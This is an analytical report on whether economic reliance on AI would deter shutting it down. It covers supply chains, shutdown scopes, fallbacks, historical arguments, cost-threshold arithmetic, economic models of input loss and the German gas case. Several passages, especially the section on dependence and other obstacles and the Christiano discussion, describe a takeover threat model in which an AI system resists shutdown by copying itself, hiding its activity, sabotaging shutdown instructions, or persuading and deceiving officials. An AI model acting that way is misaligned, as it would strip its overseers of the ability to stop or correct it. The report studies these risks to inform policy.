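# Economic dependence on AI as a deterrent to shutting it down

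## What it means to shut down an AI system

People who worry that an AI system could become dangerous are often told that its operators can simply switch it off. Oliver Sourbut wrote *Can’t we just unplug it?* after officials at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked him that question. A common reply is that nobody would switch it off, because by then too much else would stop working with it. Nicolas Papernot, who works on computer security at the University of Toronto, makes this argument in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, a report by the news agency AFP. He said that denying an AI system its computing power will get harder as businesses and institutions build AI into more of what they do, because "all of those other legitimate functions will also grind to a stop". In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said that firms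 could find their workflows disrupted overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable.

Papernot and Barlet have different events in mind, though. Barlet is thinking of losing one model, and Papernot of losing computing power, which may serve many models and much else. The harm from a shutdown depends on what is shut down, for how long, and whether anything can take over the work.

In this report, a shutdown means a developer or public authority deliberately withdrawing an AI system from service. An outage is an unplanned interruption of a computer service. Economic embedding is the degree to which firms and public services rely on AI, so that removing it causes losses.

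### How a model reaches its users

A hypothetical bank uses two AI programs. One is an assistant that answers customers' questions. A software company built it on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The other program scores every card payment for how likely it is to be fraud. It is a much smaller model that the bank trained on its own records and runs on its own servers.

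The assistant reaches a customer through a chain of companies. A developer trains the model, which produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are just a file, so to get an answer from them, somebody has to load them onto servers with suitable chips and run a new calculation for every request, which engineers call inference. The servers are in data centres, often those of a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Nearly all AI deployments depend on cloud providers for computing, storage and networking, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). The software company's application takes the customer's question, adds its own instructions, sends both to the model over the internet and shows the customer the reply.

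*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same chain as running from developer to deployer to user, sometimes through several deployers, and observes that nobody along it can see the whole. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a healthcare app whose maker fine-tunes another organisation's language model (trains it further for a special use), and warns that a flaw in an update to the underlying model can spread to countless products downstream. Withdrawing the model would affect those products in the same way. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers know the layers of the industry better than the links between its companies. It is therefore doubtful that anyone could fully list who would lose service if a given model were withdrawn.

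Each layer has its own switch, controlled by different people. The software company can withdraw the assistant. The cloud platform's controls can revoke a single program's access, which one specialist recommends to companies in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. The developer can block one account or stop inference of the model altogether, the data centre's operator can shut the facility, and the electricity company can cut the power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks such measures in six steps, from monitoring to disconnection from the grid, which comes last because it is the least precise and most costly. Stopping inference of one model leaves every other program in the data centre running, but cutting the building's power, once the backup generators are also off, stops them all, including some that have nothing to do with AI. Papernot's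 warning applies most strongly to crude switches like this.

Stopping inference leaves a model's weights intact. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop inference, end user access, suspend a single account and shut the system down, which it lists as separate actions. A company that received an emergency order would also have to preserve the weights, so it could later restart the model. The bill is not law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Lieu, its sponsor, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the session.

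The developer cannot switch off the bank's fraud program because it runs on the bank's own hardware. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) describes this arrangement, in which the user hosts its own infrastructure on a self-contained machine on its premises. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that stopping such a machine from outside would require remote access and an owner who did not tamper with the switch. Developers have the same problem with open-weight models, because they publish the weights and anyone with the hardware can run them. A developer can stop serving such a model itself, but it cannot recall the copies.

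### Four scopes

The scope of a shutdown is how much is turned off, and the narrowest scope is a single model. Developers withdraw individual models when they retire old versions, and governments can also force them to do so. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and the related model Mythos for everyone.

A wider shutdown covers everything that one developer serves. *Beyond Training* (2026) checks AI providers for emergency procedures such as limiting the rate of requests, suspending one customer, retiring one model version, and terminating the whole platform under specified catastrophic conditions. It found four vendors that offer these procedures, all only in part. Legal definitions do not always match these boundaries. In the wording that *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites, a California bill defined "full shutdown" to cover a model, its training and all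 the derivatives that the developer controls, which is more than one model but less than the developer's whole catalogue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

Switching off all frontier models differs from switching off one because rival companies own them. Thierry Poibeau of the French research centre CNRS told AFP that no single person controls AI as a whole. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order to the company concerned after finding that a serious incident has occurred. As drafted, it seems to require a separate finding for each developer. It would cover only systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, from companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

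The widest shutdown would cover all large-scale AI computing, targeting the hardware regardless of which model is running on it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) discusses the tools this would require, including ways to establish where chips are and what people use them for. Even a shutdown this broad would miss some systems. Running a model for users takes far less computing than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues point out, the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it.

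For the bank, the four scopes work out as follows.

| Scope of shutdown | Customer-service assistant | Fraud scoring | What could take over the assistant's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Stops until the software company connects another model | Keeps running | An earlier model from the same developer |
| One developer's models | Stops for longer, while the software company adapts and tests a rival's model | Keeps running | A model from another developer |
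| All frontier models | Stops in its present form | Keeps running | A smaller or older model, or call-centre staff |
| All large-scale AI computing | Stops, along with most substitutes that run in data centres | Keeps running on the bank's own servers; stops if the bank rents capacity in a facility that closes | Staff, scripted menus, perhaps a small model on the bank's own machines |

The fraud column hardly changes, and fraud scoring is arguably the program the bank can least do without. Customers can wait on the phone for a day, but a bank that cannot tell good payments from bad ones must either block its customers' cards or let fraudulent payments through. So even if banks depend on AI, we can infer little from that about how much withdrawing a frontier model would hurt them. The effect depends on which AI they use and where it runs. If the bank later replaced its fraud program with the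 same frontier model that drives the assistant, even the narrowest shutdown would disable both.

### Hours, weeks or for good

Shutting down an AI system can mean pausing it for hours, suspending it for weeks, or removing it permanently. If a bank pauses its customer service assistant for an afternoon, customers queue for a human. If the suspension lasts several weeks, the bank has to find more staff or another model, and some customers may leave. Permanent removal forces the bank to rebuild the service, but it pays for that only once.

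The harm a shutdown does depends on notice as well as length, so a longer shutdown is not always worse. According to OpenAI's public page of retirements, which *Beyond Training* cites, the company warns customers by email before retiring a model and gives them a documented period in which to move. These retirements are permanent, but a customer who moves in time should lose little. The same customer might lose more in a single afternoon if the model vanished without warning at noon on a working day.

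Stopping a model is least disruptive before anyone outside the company uses it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments. No customers lost a service. *The Law of Stop*, which recounts the episode, also reviews corporate safety frameworks, one of which calls for withholding deployment when the risk is unacceptable but has no provision for a model already running. The argument from dependence applies after deployment, when customers have built on the model and the company can no longer stop it in private.

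### Fallback and substitutability

A fallback is whatever does the work once an AI system is gone: another model, an older one, ordinary software or people. Substitutability is how quickly and fully the fallback can replace the system. The fastest fallback may not be the most complete. An older model might take over from the bank's assistant within the hour and answer most questions, though less well. Trained staff could answer all of them, but if the bank had closed its call centre two years earlier, it would need months to hire and train new staff.

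Companies have some control over how quickly customers can switch to a fallback when an AI system is shut down. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* observes that model providers can lock customers in by bundling their own developer tools and specialised features. Locked-in customers take longer to switch. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that large companies have the money to invest in a range of models, while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same few frontier models. This is a vendor's judgement and he gave no figures, but the mechanism is plausible. Governments could also make switching faster. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers might have to move services that depend on a disabled model to a backup system or an earlier version.

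A fallback only helps if it is outside the scope of the shutdown. A bank that keeps an earlier model from the same developer in reserve is protected if its current model is shut down, but not if all of that developer's models are. A contract with a second developer covers that wider loss, but not a shutdown of every frontier model at once. Because a wider shutdown leaves fewer substitutes, an estimate of the harm from one kind of shutdown does not automatically apply to another.

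### Dependence and the other obstacles

Economic dependence is only one of several reasons people doubt that anyone could switch off a dangerous AI system. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the simple shutdown argument assumes that people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Dependence bears on the last assumption. When dependence is the obstacle, the operators know about the danger and have a working switch, but they leave the system on because they judge that the losses from stopping it would be worse, or because the people who would bear those losses talk them out of it.

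A system that resists shutdown poses a different problem from economic dependence, because its operators want to turn it off and fail. It might copy itself elsewhere, hide what it is doing or sabotage the shutdown instruction. The AI Kill Switch Act covers the two problems in separate clauses. Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction is one of the incidents that would justify an emergency order, while the risk that a shutdown measure could disrupt critical infrastructure is for officials to weigh when they write the rules.

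Cutting the power to an AI system would also be difficult, whether or not anyone depended on the system. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally do it quickly. Officials might not be able to find the right building, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running when the grid connection failed.

A claim that a country cannot shut down AI may be about jurisdiction rather than economic dependence. In September 2026, a UK government spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" because blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

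In practice the obstacles can combine. Colgan and colleagues note that a developer may refuse to act for commercial reasons, and that a capable system could persuade or deceive the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. A system acting to avoid shutdown could point to the disruption it would cause to hospitals and banks. But each obstacle requires different evidence. Laboratory tests can examine whether a model can evade its operators, engineers and lawyers can assess whether a utility can cut power to a data centre, and what people will put up with losing depends on economics and politics.

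### The strong claim and the weak claim

The argument from dependence has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that dependence makes shutdown politically impossible, so a government or developer would not switch the system off even if it had the means to do so and good reason to think the system dangerous. The weak version is that dependence makes shutdown costlier, later and less likely than it would be if fewer people relied on the system.

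The strong claim is doubtful if governments have knowingly accepted losses as large as the ones a shutdown would cause. Such cases don't refute the weak claim, because it is a comparison. Refuting it would require showing that heavy reliance makes no difference to whether or when the authorities act. The weak claim is also easier to underrate, but if a system is getting more dangerous by the week, a decision that comes a month late may be little better than no decision.

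Neither claim means much without a stated scope and duration. "Nobody would dare switch it off" could be true of permanently shutting down all large-scale AI computing but false of shutting down one model for an afternoon.

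## The argument that dependence prevents a shutdown

The idea that people could come to rely on machines too heavily to give them up is older than computers. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, signing himself "Cellarius", wrote a letter to the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he imagined machines evolving as animals had and becoming humanity's masters, and he called for people to destroy every machine. He expected readers to object that destroying them all was impossible, and he answered that if so, "the mischief is already done" and people are already the machines' servants. TechSpot reported that in January 2025 a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy posted the letter as an early contribution to the debate about pausing AI.

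Butler's answer is hasty. People might refuse to give up steam engines because they cannot live without them, or because the engines are useful and Butler's fears are groundless. The refusal is a problem only if there is separate evidence that the machines are dangerous, and the same is true of AI.

Butler rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865, according to his preface to *Erewhon*, the satirical novel he published in 1872. Its narrator visits a country whose people have destroyed their machines, and translates the treatise that persuaded them to do it. In the chapter called *The Machines*, the treatise's author warns that suddenly withdrawing steam power would leave society worse off than before steam, because the population had grown with machines to support it. The effect would be like doubling the number of people with no more food. "We managed without it before" is therefore a weak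 reply to the argument from dependence, because the people who managed without it had not yet arranged their lives around it.

The same treatise describes a train driver who can stop his engine whenever he pleases, but "he can only please to do so at certain points" that other people have chosen. He does what they want because they supply his food and warmth. An AI company's engineers are in a similar position. They may be able to stop a model in minutes, but they work for a company that earns its money by keeping the model running.

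The Erewhonians do destroy their machines. After several years of wrangling over whether to spare a mangle that washerwomen use, they abolish the inventions of the previous 271 years, and the civil wars that follow nearly ruin the country. In Butler's story, dependence makes the shutdown late and very destructive but does not prevent it, which is the weak claim. Butler was also not entirely serious. He wrote to Charles Darwin on 11 May 1872 that he had only wanted to show how a little ingenuity could defend an absurd proposition.

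E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) shows how people can give up a fallback long before they need it, simply because they have stopped using it. Its characters live underground, where a single Machine feeds, clothes and houses them. They abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface, and almost nobody minds, because few still want to go. They seldom use the airships either, but keep them because they have become part of the Machine's system. Nobody understands the Machine beyond their own duties. When the light later dims and the air turns foul, people complain loudly and try useless remedies. Nobody chooses to switch the Machine off, so in the terms used here its failure is an outage rather than a shutdown.

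The best-known version of the argument comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. The New York Times and the Washington Post published the manifesto under duress in 1995. Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and reprinted it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for the magazine Wired.

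Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions gave better results. He did not expect people to hand over power on purpose, or machines to seize it. Eventually, he argued, the decisions needed to keep the system running would be too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". This is the strong claim at its most extreme, since shutting down would do as much harm as any danger it could avert. But Kaczynski assumed that machines do everything better than people and that the economy needs no human effort, so we can infer little from his conclusion about a society in which AI does a tenth of the work.

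Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies in the first place, and took as his model the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. That precedent is encouraging for stopping a technology early, but it is less helpful for stopping one that businesses already depend on, because ordinary businesses did not depend on biological weapons.

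### Christiano, Sourbut and Kulveit

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a gradual loss of control in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises the first half of the essay as arguing that easily measured goals are easier to optimise than other goals, and that machine learning widens the gap. AI therefore pushes the measurable goals far past the point where they match what people want. If the bank from the previous section judged its customer-service assistant by the share of complaints it closed, the model might learn to wear customers down until they gave up. The figures would look excellent, and anyone who wanted to withdraw the assistant would have to argue against them. The critique raises three objections to Christiano's story and considers none of them decisive, but still doubts that the story is likely enough to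 worry about.

Christiano spoke more directly about going back in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He described a world in which people have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves. He said that they would have no other options and that the system could clearly stop them. In time, he said, nobody could reverse the change, because almost all of the "people" doing anything would not want to. He put the word in quotation marks, apparently to include AI systems. His prediction draws on both dependence, because people would have no other options, and resistance, because the system could stop them. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he pictured a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. Few people in such a world could judge whether a shutdown was safe.

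Oliver Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?* lists dependence as one of six properties that make a system hard to switch off. The other five are gaining power too fast for anyone to react, escaping notice, having no single point of failure, defending itself, and spreading. Sourbut thinks any one of the six can be enough. He distinguishes two effects of dependence. Switching off a system that other valuable things rely on is less attractive to everyone, and the people who own those things have a reason to resist. He suggests that the second effect may matter more, because it raises the question of who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it" are. He gives climate policy as an example of the difficulty, since people who depend on the present energy system have reasons to oppose changing it even when the danger is fairly clear.

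Sourbut expected this kind of collateral damage to be the first thing to make AI hard to unplug. He added that emotional attachment to AI systems might create as much pressure as economic reliance. His version is close to the weak claim. A reader commenting on the post made the strong claim, predicting that it will become "unthinkable to pull the plug" even if everyone agreed there was a 1% chance that the systems would be used to cause human extinction.

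*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same outcome could come about without a sudden failure or a plotting AI. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does the work instead, people lose this leverage. A strike doesn't threaten an employer who can run the business without the strikers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. One might add that such a state would lose revenue by shutting AI down.

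Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people might not notice this and coordinate to stop it, because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend their profits on influencing policy and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. The paper is about people losing influence in general, and a shutdown is only one example of what they could no longer bring about.

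People who welcome AI also make this argument. The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, which opposes pausing AI, predicts that lawmakers will at some point be unable to "kill AI" because it will be too decentralised and too useful, and too many powerful people will depend on it. The essay says lawmakers cannot get rid of the internet or the interstate highways for the same reasons.

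### The argument in steps

Each of these writers supplies part of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Each decision to adopt AI is sensible for the person or company that makes it, because AI does the work better or more cheaply.
2. Once AI does the work, the fallbacks decay. Companies let staff go, skills fade and nobody maintains the old software.
3. Removing AI would impose losses on identifiable people, and they would oppose it.
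4. Anyone who gives up AI loses ground to rivals who keep it, whether those rivals are companies or countries.
5. The evidence that the AI is dangerous is disputed.
6. Therefore no authority acts in time.

The first five are empirical claims, and some are easier to check than others. Surveys and company accounts can show whether AI brings in more than it costs. A firm that bought AI mainly because others were buying it will lose little if the AI is shut down. Studies of people who lose access to AI can show how much fallbacks deteriorate. Kulveit and colleagues add a complication they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which people and companies stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. A hospital might train fewer radiologists years before AI can replace them, so the fallback could shrink sooner than figures on AI use would suggest.

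Premise 3 combines a claim about the size of the losses with a claim about politics. The people who would lose from a shutdown know who they are and can lobby against it, but the people it would save usually do not know that it would save them. Premise 4 depends on whether competitors also stop, since a shutdown that binds all of them puts none of them behind. Premise 5 is the hardest to test in advance because it concerns evidence that does not exist yet.

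Even if all five are true, the conclusion does not follow without some account of how authorities decide. In the simplest account, an authority thinks there is a probability *p* that the system will cause a disaster costing *H*, and that shutting it down would prevent the disaster at a cost of *C*. The authority should then shut the system down when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *H*. In an invented example, if the disaster would cost $1 trillion and the shutdown $10 billion, the authority should act once it thinks the chance of disaster is above 1%. If businesses' growing reliance on the system raises the cost of a shutdown to $100 billion, the threshold rises to 10%.

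This arithmetic expresses the weak claim that dependence raises the threshold, so the authority needs better evidence and will probably wait longer for it. The strong claim needs a threshold that no evidence could reach. Since a probability cannot exceed 100%, the shutdown would have to do at least as much harm as the disaster. Kaczynski's scenario meets that condition because switching off is suicide. The comment under Sourbut's post does not obviously meet it, because a 1% chance of extinction would justify a very harmful shutdown. The comment's claim is plausible only if officials do not weigh the harms this way. They may not, because a shutdown brings complaints and losses at once, while the minister who orders it may never be able to show that it prevented anything.

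This calculation also changes over time. As more companies build on the system, stopping it becomes more expensive, but new tests and incidents may also settle whether it is dangerous. Waiting makes a shutdown less likely if reliance grows faster than the evidence, though an authority that hesitates this year may still act next year if the evidence comes faster. The claim that no authority acts in time is therefore a prediction that reliance will outpace evidence, and none of these writers measures how fast either is growing.

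### "Dependence is a choice"

Premise 2 describes neglect, which people can stop. A bank, for example, can choose to keep its call centre open. Sourbut suggests either avoiding dependence on increasingly capable and unproven systems, or planning how to relieve the harm when a shutdown becomes necessary. The bank could keep a contract with a second developer and send it some of the calls every month to make sure that switching works. If enough companies did this, a shutdown would do less harm and the threshold for ordering one would fall. Joy likewise thought that people could still change course on technology in general.

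Defenders of the argument reply with premise 4. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, and those who resist the pressure to adopt AI to eventually lose out to those who don't. A bank that pays for an idle call centre has higher costs than a competitor without one. A regulator could remove the disadvantage at home by requiring every bank to keep one, but foreign banks would still have lower costs. Kulveit and colleagues would then expect the industry to use its growing wealth to fight the rule.

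This reply is convincing only for expensive fallbacks. Keeping hundreds of trained staff in reserve might well bankrupt a bank in a price war, but a standby contract with another developer would not. If every frontier model stops, though, the contract is no help and the bank needs the staff.

### "One model is not all of AI"

Butler wanted to destroy machinery in general, Kaczynski imagined machines doing all the work, and Christiano and Kulveit and colleagues write about whole societies. An official is more likely to face a decision about one model from one company, and most of the premises are weaker in that case. The fallback is another model, and it does not decay, because other customers use it every day. The loss is the cost of switching plus whatever the second model does worse, which may be small. Premise 4 partly reverses, since the rivals who gain include other AI developers, who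 would welcome the customers. A US order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which refutes the strong claim for single models.

The usual reply is that switching off one model may be easy but useless. Kulveit and colleagues warn that making individual systems do what their designers intend would not prevent gradual disempowerment, because the harm comes from how the whole economy uses AI. Removing one well-behaved model would therefore do little good. The comment under Sourbut's post gives a different reason, which is that a much more capable AI could emerge inside a system people already depend on and link it with others, so that the danger and the essential services share the same infrastructure. A replacement model may also have the same fault as the original if developers train their models in similar ways.

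People who make these replies accept that a narrow shutdown is possible and argue about wider ones instead, so they have to explain why many systems would share the danger. In some cases, one company's training run may go wrong while its competitors' models are sound, and officials can then switch off the faulty model and its customers can move to a competitor's.

### "A disaster would change everything"

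Premise 5 depends on people continuing to disagree about the danger. A large enough accident could end the disagreement within days. In the extreme case described in the Mercatus Center essay, millions of people would fight back by destroying computers, networks and robots once it was evident that an AI sought to destroy humanity. A much smaller disaster could also change the politics, because it would create identifiable victims who could lobby. Until then, the only identifiable people with a stake in the decision are those who would lose from a shutdown.

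The same essay replies that the United States did not ban driving even though more than 350,000 people died on its roads in a decade. Some urban freeways seriously damaged the neighbourhoods they cut through, yet even with federal money available, removing the worst of them is difficult because so many people use them. The essay predicts that many people would embrace even a rogue AI as long as the damage fell on others.

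Road deaths are good evidence that people will tolerate steady, scattered harm from something useful, but poor evidence of how they would react if an AI system killed thousands in an afternoon. Most road deaths happen a few at a time, at a rate people have been used to for generations, and each driver can believe that careful driving will keep them safe. Gradual disempowerment is more like road deaths. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that may appear to thrive while people lose control of it, without any single disastrous day. Waiting for a disaster to change people's minds would not work against that kind of danger.

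A separate difficulty is that the first disaster might be the one that the shutdown was supposed to prevent. If a dangerous system causes smaller accidents first, a society that relies on it more will probably need a worse accident before it acts. If there are no smaller accidents or other warnings, the system stays on because nobody knows that it is dangerous, and even a society with excellent fallbacks would leave it running.

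## Economic models of losing an input

The rule that an authority should act when *p* × *H* is greater than *C* assumes that a shutdown would prevent the disaster. It may not, because copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation and a replacement model may have the same fault. If a shutdown has only a probability *q* of preventing the disaster, the authority should act when *q* × *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*q* × *H*).

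In the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster, both thresholds double if the shutdown has only a 50% chance of success. The government should then act when the probability of disaster is above 2%, assuming the shutdown costs $10 billion. If growing reliance raises that cost to $100 billion, the threshold is 20%.

The extra evidence this requires is easier to see in odds. A probability of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4, which is about 12 times higher. By Bayes' rule, a government that has just reached the old threshold would need a further finding that is about 12 times more likely to come from a dangerous system than from a safe one. The same tenfold rise in cost requires stronger evidence when the original threshold is higher. If the threshold rises from 8% to 80%, the finding would have to be about 46 times more likely to come from a dangerous system.

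The strong claim also becomes easier to satisfy once the calculation includes *q*. If a shutdown has a one in ten chance of working, a cost of $100 billion is enough to rule it out, even though the disaster would do ten times as much harm.

Wider shutdowns tend to be more effective and more expensive. Suppose that withdrawing one model costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of averting a $1 trillion disaster, while withdrawing every frontier model costs $100 billion and has an 80% chance. The narrow shutdown is worth ordering once the disaster is more than 1% likely. The wide one is better only above about 14%, where its extra chance of success justifies the extra $99 billion. A government that refuses to switch off all frontier AI may therefore still have good reason to switch off one model.

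### A pause or a permanent removal

A government can also start with a pause. Suppose that permanently removing the system costs $100 billion and would certainly prevent the $1 trillion disaster, which officials think is 5% likely. Removing it immediately is not worthwhile, because 5% of $1 trillion is only $50 billion. But a month's pause might cost $5 billion and give investigators time to find out whether the system is dangerous. If it is safe, the developer turns it back on. If it is dangerous, the government removes it and is $900 billion better off after paying for the removal. A 5% chance of saving $900 billion is worth $45 billion, nine times the cost of the pause. With these numbers, a pause is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.6%.

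Nearly all of that benefit comes from the investigation. If a month of testing is inconclusive, the government has spent $5 billion to postpone the decision. The example also assumes that a month without the system costs a small fraction of what permanent removal costs. Whether that is true depends on how quickly people can find another way to do the work.

### Hulten's theorem

An economist might start replacing these invented costs with real ones by looking at what people pay for the input. In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that, in an efficient economy, a small percentage change in one producer's productivity changes total output by that percentage times the producer's sales as a share of GDP. If an industry's sales equal 1% of GDP and it becomes 10% less productive, output falls by about 0.1%. Similarly, a small percentage cut in the supply of an input reduces output by about that percentage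 times spending on the input as a share of output.

One economic argument is that firms buy more of an input until another dollar's worth adds only a dollar to what they produce, so its price reflects what they would lose by having slightly less of it. By this reasoning, shutting down AI would do little harm as long as spending on it was a small part of the economy.

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows why Hulten's theorem fails for large cuts. It compares Walmart with electricity production in the United States, each with sales of roughly 4% of GDP. The theorem predicts the same effect for both, but losing much of the electricity supply would be worse because Walmart's shoppers can go to another store.

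The price of an input reflects its least valuable use, the one a buyer would give up first. A hospital that loses 1% of its electricity can dim the corridors, but one that loses half may have to close operating theatres. As the input gets scarcer, buyers pay more for what remains and its share of spending rises, so an estimate based on the share before the cut understates the damage. Baqaee and Farhi correct for this by also using the change in the share. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, their correction raises the estimated loss from 0.23% of world output to 0.61%.

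### Working out the loss

How much output falls when an input is lost depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of zero, production needs its inputs in fixed proportions, just as each car needs one steering wheel, so losing half of one input halves output.

In the simplest economy that Baqaee and Farhi analyse, workers cannot move between industries, and output follows a formula with a constant elasticity. For an input with a 1% share, the formula is

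*Y* = (0.01 × *A*^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.99)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where *A* is the fraction of the input that remains, σ is the elasticity and *Y* is output as a fraction of what it was before. At an elasticity of 0.5 both exponents are −1, so the sum is easy to do by hand. With half the input left, *Y* = 1 ÷ (0.01 × 2 + 0.99) = 0.990, a loss of 1.0%. At an elasticity of exactly 1 the formula reduces to *A* raised to the power 0.01, which gives a loss of 0.7%. That is also what Hulten's theorem gives when the cut is measured in logarithms. At 0.1 the loss is 18%.

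| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if the input falls by 20% | If it falls by 50% | If it falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 18% | 83% |
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 90% |

Being able to substitute even a little for a lost input makes a very large difference when the input is cut by 20%, but hardly any when it is cut by 90%. Substitution that would comfortably absorb the loss of a fifth of an economy's AI might therefore be useless if the economy lost nearly all of it.

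Studies that Baqaee and Farhi cite find that elasticities of substitution between different industries' products are well below 1 over a year or two, and sometimes close to zero. Elasticities are much higher between firms in the same industry, because customers can usually buy from a competitor. If AI follows the same pattern, losing one developer's model is like losing Walmart, because customers could usually switch to a competitor. Losing every frontier model may be more like losing electricity, which other products can't easily replace.

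### Going back to the old method

A complete shutdown removes all of the input, and the formula then implies that output falls to zero at any elasticity of 1 or below. This is absurd, because economies produced a great deal before frontier models existed. The formula leaves out the possibility of doing the work as people did it before.

Suppose the bank's customer-service assistant costs $3 million a year and does the work of a call centre that cost $10 million a year. If the bank loses the assistant for good, it can reopen the call centre for an extra $7 million a year. That loss equals what the assistant saved, which is much less than the value of being able to answer customers at all.

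The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. Suppose it produces *Y*₁ a year with AI and could produce *Y*₀ with the best methods that don't use AI. After a shutdown people can go back to producing *Y*₀, so the long-run loss is at most *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, the output AI added. If AI raised output by 2%, the yearly loss cannot exceed that 2% once everyone has adjusted, however low the elasticity was at first. The loss could be smaller if people have found better methods in the meantime. If AI had doubled output, the loss could be very large.

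This limit holds only if the old method still exists and is adequate. Butler's treatise casts doubt on this in the case of steam. If a hospital stops training radiologists, *Y*₀ falls, and the maximum loss from a shutdown rises even if AI is no more useful than before.

In another version of the simple economy in Baqaee and Farhi, workers can switch industries freely. Halving the productivity of an industry with a 1% share, at an elasticity of 0.1, then reduces output by just under 1%, instead of 18% when workers can't move. If 1% of the workforce did a job that now takes twice as many people, another 1% can move into it, and the economy loses roughly what those workers produced in their old jobs.

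People need time to retrain, so the 18% figure is closer to the truth at first and the 1% figure is closer later. A long shutdown therefore costs more in total than a short one, but usually less per day. Imagine an economy that produces $1 trillion a year, of which AI adds 2%. If output falls by 10% in the first three months after a shutdown while companies look for replacements, those months cost $25 billion. Once everyone has gone back to the old methods, a whole year without AI costs $20 billion. Because a three-month pause would be expensive in this economy, the case for starting with one would be weaker than it appeared in the earlier example.

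### Germany without Russian gas

The best real test of these models began in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Germany was buying about 55% of its gas from Russia, and Germans argued about whether to stop. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022), published less than two weeks after the invasion, used Baqaee and Farhi's model to predict that losing Russian energy would cut Germany's GDP by between 0.5% and 3%, compared with a fall of 4.5% in the first year of the pandemic.

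Industry expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, asked a newspaper, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" He and others feared a cascade in which a gas shortage would stop the glass furnaces, then the makers of medicine bottles, and eventually hospitals. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6% to 12% of output. The chancellor, Olaf Scholz, called it irresponsible to rely on the economists' mathematical models.

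Much of the disagreement was about substitution. *Economic consequences of a sudden stop of energy imports*, one of the gloomier forecasts, put the direct loss at 3.2% to 8% of GDP, or 1.2% to 3% if Germany could easily buy gas elsewhere. It projected that lower spending would reduce GDP by another 2% to 4% in the short run.

Germany decided to keep buying Russian gas, but Russia cut supplies in June 2022 and stopped them completely at the end of August. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) examined the aftermath in *The Power of Substitution*. On the figures available in October 2023, German GDP grew by nearly 2% over 2022, shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Growth figures cannot show the exact loss from the cutoff, because nobody knows how the economy would have done with the gas. But if the loss had been 12%, the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12%, which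 is not credible.

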